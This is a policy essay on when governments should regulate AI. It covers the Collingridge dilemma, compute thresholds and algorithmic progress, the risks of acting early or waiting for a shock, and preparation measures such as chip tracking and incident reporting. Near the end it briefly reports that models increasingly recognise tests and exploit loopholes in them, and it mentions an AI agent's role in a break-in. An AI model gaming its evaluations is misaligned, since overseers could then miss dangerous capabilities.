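Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem of when to act. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended keeping several technical options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. That advice conflicts with compute governance, which is easiest when a few huge data centres do most of the AI computing.

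Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge denied that anyone could have such an idea early on. Croy replies that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

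Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but not crippling. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have managed new technologies well when the type of harm was already familiar, as with pollution from burning fuel. They have also done well with nuclear power and aviation, where competent organisations run a limited number of facilities with several layers of safety. They have struggled with diffuse, loosely defined technologies, and the article puts AI in that group. Training the largest models is more like nuclear power because it takes place in a few enormous facilities, but the use of a finished model can be very diffuse.

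The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Collingridge thought late control would be slow and expensive, but the report warns that a sudden leap in capabilities could make late control impossible. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

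### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He imagines an agreement under which states ban training above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They also track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check one another's compliance. People could still use existing AI systems.

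Barnett then lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder or impossible. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These are his own judgements, and he does not estimate how likely each development is or when it might happen.

The spread of chips is in the "difficult" group. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easy to find. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing, smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and states that expect a ban might hide a stockpile. The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total, because even a small share could be enough for a large secret training run.

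Dangerous models are in the "almost impossible" group. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. Keeping a model private does not fully solve the problem, because training makes many copies of the weights on different machines, and a government cannot reliably prove to a rival that it has deleted them all.

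Growing dependence on AI takes effect more slowly. As companies, armed forces and individuals come to rely on AI, the visible drawbacks of restraint increase, and investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett thinks this dependence is difficult to reverse, but that governments could still reverse AI companies' growing political influence.

None of these developments has a clear "point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep the option of restraint, because a clear signal may come too late.

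His argument applies most strongly to the strict agreement he has in mind. He acknowledges that close monitoring of training matters less to governments that would accept much lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability or companies' safety reports. Those milder policies could still work after chips had spread considerably, so the window he describes closes first for the strictest restraints.

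### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress is the easiest of Barnett's pathways to quantify. If a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today and the compute required falls threefold every year, that requirement would drop below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> shortly after the second year and reach about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after the third. By then, a data centre at the limit in President Biden's 2023 order could do the training in about ten hours instead of almost twelve days.

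*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power every year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years.

The table shows the compute required for the same capability at three possible rates of progress.

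| Yearly fall in required compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, that range alone would put the requirement between about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

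Other methods give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same capability and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It describes this method as quite unreliable. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights, and few people would expect such a rate to hold for three years.

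These rates may not continue under restraint. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from methods that help mainly at large scale. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new type of neural network and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, small clusters benefit less than the averages imply, and a limit on compute might slow the decline in required compute. A threshold would then last longer than the table suggests, though it would still need regular updates.

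### The case against acting early

Lawmakers who write rules before a danger appears have to guess what it will be, and they may be wrong about both the technology and the measure. Caputo notes that the EU's AI Act applies to "models", which was a reasonable choice when officials drafted it. By early 2025, "systems" and "agents", which combine models with other software, were becoming important sources of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how researchers easily got round legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

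A poor rule can also be hard to remove, as the 1997 American law on computer exports showed. Companies and agencies that have organised themselves around a measure have some reason to keep it.

Another weakness of the case for acting early is its reliance on probability estimates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because there is no past data to calibrate a prediction. On this view, a government that restricts AI because of such an estimate is acting on little more than intuition. It also gives up benefits in medicine, research and education, and these losses are hard to notice because they include treatments that were never discovered.

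Early campaigns also have political drawbacks. Leicht, who warned in 2024 that they provoke organised opposition, doubted that two years of effort had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. He expected medium-sized harms to raise awareness anyway, so the campaigns may have used up goodwill unnecessarily. They also tied safety advocates to groups with other aims. To save the EU's AI Act, for example, advocates had to ally with a broad coalition whose demands were unpopular with industry and many right-wing parties.

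This is a strong case against detailed, binding limits on systems that nobody has built, but a weaker case for delay in general. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence, and used the delay to protect their business. That history doesn't show that today's calls for evidence are insincere, but governments that simply wait won't necessarily get the evidence, because companies hold much of it. Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI capabilities jump without any large warning shots first.

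### A late warning can lead to the wrong response

The case for waiting also depends on governments responding sensibly when the warning comes. Leicht doubts that they will in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, citing France's response to German belligerence in the early 1930s. France sped up work on the Maginot Line, fortifications along the German border designed for an assault like those of the First World War. It finished the line in 1938, but in 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes.

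The warning may never come. If AI companies' safeguards stop most amateurs, the first successful misuse may be very large and carried out by a determined, well-funded group. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses could build up for years without any one month looking like a crisis.

Even a real disaster might not look like an AI disaster. A cyberattack that relied on AI could resemble the work of an unusually skilled group, and investigators might discover AI's role long after politicians had lost interest. The natural response would be to improve cybersecurity and ignore the models. Britain's cyber agency responded similarly to the attacks of autumn 2026. Its advice was probably sound for those attacks, but it would do nothing about a more capable model.

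The first shock could also involve a less important problem. Leicht imagines a deepfake that causes a stock market panic and leads to rules on deepfakes. Politicians would by then have taken sides and passed laws, so they would be harder to persuade after a later, more important event. He expects governments to build "at the very best" one AI Maginot Line, so where they build it matters a great deal.

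The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 only partly fits this account, because OpenAI disclosed its agent's role and the White House soon took notice even though the harm was limited.

One of Leicht's two essays warns against acting early and the other against waiting for a shock, but both leave room for preparation. In the first, he recommends building expert public institutions, such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which meet less resistance than regulation and can advise with authority later. In the second, he wants investigators to become much faster at tracing harm to AI, so that they have an answer while people are still paying attention.

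### A worked choice between waiting, preparing and acting

A simple example shows when preparation is better than waiting or acting at once. Suppose unchecked harm from AI would cost 100 units, full restraint now would cost 20, and preparing would cost 1. A government that has prepared can impose restraint later for 10, perhaps because it then knows better what to target. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual costs.

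Let *p* be the probability that AI turns out to be dangerous, and *q* the probability that the signal comes too late if it does. A government that waits without preparing cannot prevent the harm, so its expected loss is 100*p*. One that acts now loses 20 whether or not AI is dangerous. A government that prepares loses 1 immediately. If AI is dangerous, it loses another 10 when the signal comes in time and another 100 when it comes too late, for an average of 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 10 + 90*q*. Its total expected loss is therefore 1 + *p*(10 + 90*q*).

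| Probability of danger (*p*) | Probability of a late signal (*q*) | Waiting | Preparing | Acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.55 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 28.5 | 20 |

If there is an even chance that the signal comes late, preparing is better than waiting when the probability of danger is above about 2 per cent, and better than acting now when it is below about 35 per cent. Someone who thinks danger is unlikely but not negligible therefore has good reason to prepare, while someone who thinks it is as likely as not should prefer restraint now.

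The table also separates disagreement about how likely danger is from disagreement about whether a warning will come in time, which people often confuse. If two officials both put the probability of danger at 0.5, the one who expects a timely signal nine times out of ten should prepare, while the one who expects it only half the time should act now. Much of the difference between Leicht's 2024 essay and Barnett's paper is about the warning, since Leicht expected smaller harms to come first and Barnett thinks governments may pass the critical point without noticing.

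The less Barnett trusts the signal, the weaker the case for preparing becomes compared with restraint now, yet his proposals stop short of a halt. They make the most sense if they also make a late signal less likely, as better monitoring of AI capabilities would. When the probability of danger is 0.2, cutting the chance of a late signal from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the expected loss by 3.6 units, more than three times the burden of preparing.

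The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the possibility that restraint fails. One country's limits may achieve little if a rival continues, and developers may evade those limits. Suppose restraint fails 30 per cent of the time, whether it comes now or later. At *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the expected loss would be 26 from acting now, 20 from waiting and 15 from preparing. If *p* were 0.5 instead, acting now and preparing would be nearly equal, at 35 and 36.

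False alarms would make preparing less worthwhile, because a government might impose restraint for nothing. The formula somewhat overstates the harm of waiting, since an unprepared government could still improvise. The example also treats the probabilities as fixed, but a backlash against early restraint could make later restraint harder to impose. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p*. However, a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose, and choosing to wait means acting as though the risk were very small.

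### What preparation could include

Barnett's first proposal is to track AI chips. New chips could carry a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports their location, and the chips would not work without it. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few places that inspectors can find. The Chip Security Act would be a step in this direction, but it is aimed at smuggling, so officials would still learn little about how developers use chips in American data centres, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

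Barnett also wants to keep chip production concentrated in a few factories that inspectors could monitor. Controls on chipmaking equipment help do this, but a long ban on chip sales may undermine it by spurring a rival to develop its own chip industry.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the complete set of technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development an "Off Switch". They argue that even people who oppose a halt should want humanity to be able to carry one out. But they also favour using it, which gives opponents a reason to see preparation as the first step toward a ban. They rate building the switch and then halting as a medium risk for harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. Preparation may therefore be dangerous as well as expensive, because a government that can monitor every large computer could misuse that power.

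Reporting duties are less intrusive. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They argue that limited evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce more evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, reports on how much compute developers use and where it is, written shutdown procedures, and prompt reports of serious incidents. An imperfect compute threshold does little harm when it triggers duties like these, because the usual result of a mistake is some unnecessary paperwork.

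A legal duty to record risks would also change companies' incentives. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to document risks, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Without a duty, a careful company that records a risk may end up worse off than a careless one that does not.

Critics say that reports will lead to stricter rules, and the Trump administration had the same fear about Biden's reporting requirement. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The reply is reasonable, but it will not reassure a company that expects the information to persuade them.

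Even people who are cautious about regulation have come to support reporting. A 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise it, partly because some of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Several of the article's authors then worked on the expert report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. In that report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept evidence from forecasts, simulations and historical cases as well as from observed harm. They note that people can predict that a nuclear weapon could do great damage without seeing one explode. They recommend incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

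A law could go a step further and set requirements in advance that apply only once a model shows a certain capability. For instance, if a test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would have to add safeguards or delay its release. Developers would bear most of the cost only when the capability appeared, which partly addresses Leicht's complaint that costs come before benefits. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated voluntary frameworks, some of which work this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

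Much depends on whether action requires proof of danger or only doubt about safety. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Acting on doubt makes a late response less likely but produces more false alarms. Google sets an early-warning level below the point at which it would consider a capability critical, which gives it some time to prepare.

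A capability trigger depends on a reliable test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. A law that named one test could also become outdated, as a compute threshold can. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to make sure they can replace a metric as well as change its value.

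Giving rules expiry dates would follow Collingridge's advice to make decisions that can be corrected. A mistaken limit can do less lasting damage if it ends after three years unless legislators renew it, and the renewal deadline gives them a set time to examine the evidence. But opponents can then end the limit just by preventing a vote. Legislators can instead arrange for a suspended rule to return unless somebody acts, as BIS did with the affiliates rule.

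Expiry dates work better for costly restrictions than for record-keeping requirements. A government can reimpose a limit on training that lapses by mistake, provided nobody has released a dangerous model in the meantime. But if chip tracking lapses for two years, the missing records may be impossible to reconstruct.

### Would governments prepare without a shock?

Some governments have already acted, as California did with SB 53, but progress was slow. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required developers to report their use of compute, and only the EU had an incident-reporting duty in force or enacted. They cite research suggesting that governments generally invest too little in gathering evidence when designing institutions.

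Chip tracking advanced instead because its sponsors in Congress presented it as a measure against China. That argument offers little support for monitoring AI training in the United States.

The EU already had a bill under way and was able to add a power to designate risky models by their capabilities. Binding rules triggered by a model's capabilities have had less success in Washington, where even the alarm over Claude Mythos led only to a voluntary test.

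International verification seems the least likely to come early. Barnett thinks world leaders would not accept intrusive inspections today, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them for nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But the first START treaty was signed in 1991, more than four decades after the first Soviet nuclear test. Even if the compute required for a given AI capability fell only threefold each year, an agreement on AI would need to come much sooner.
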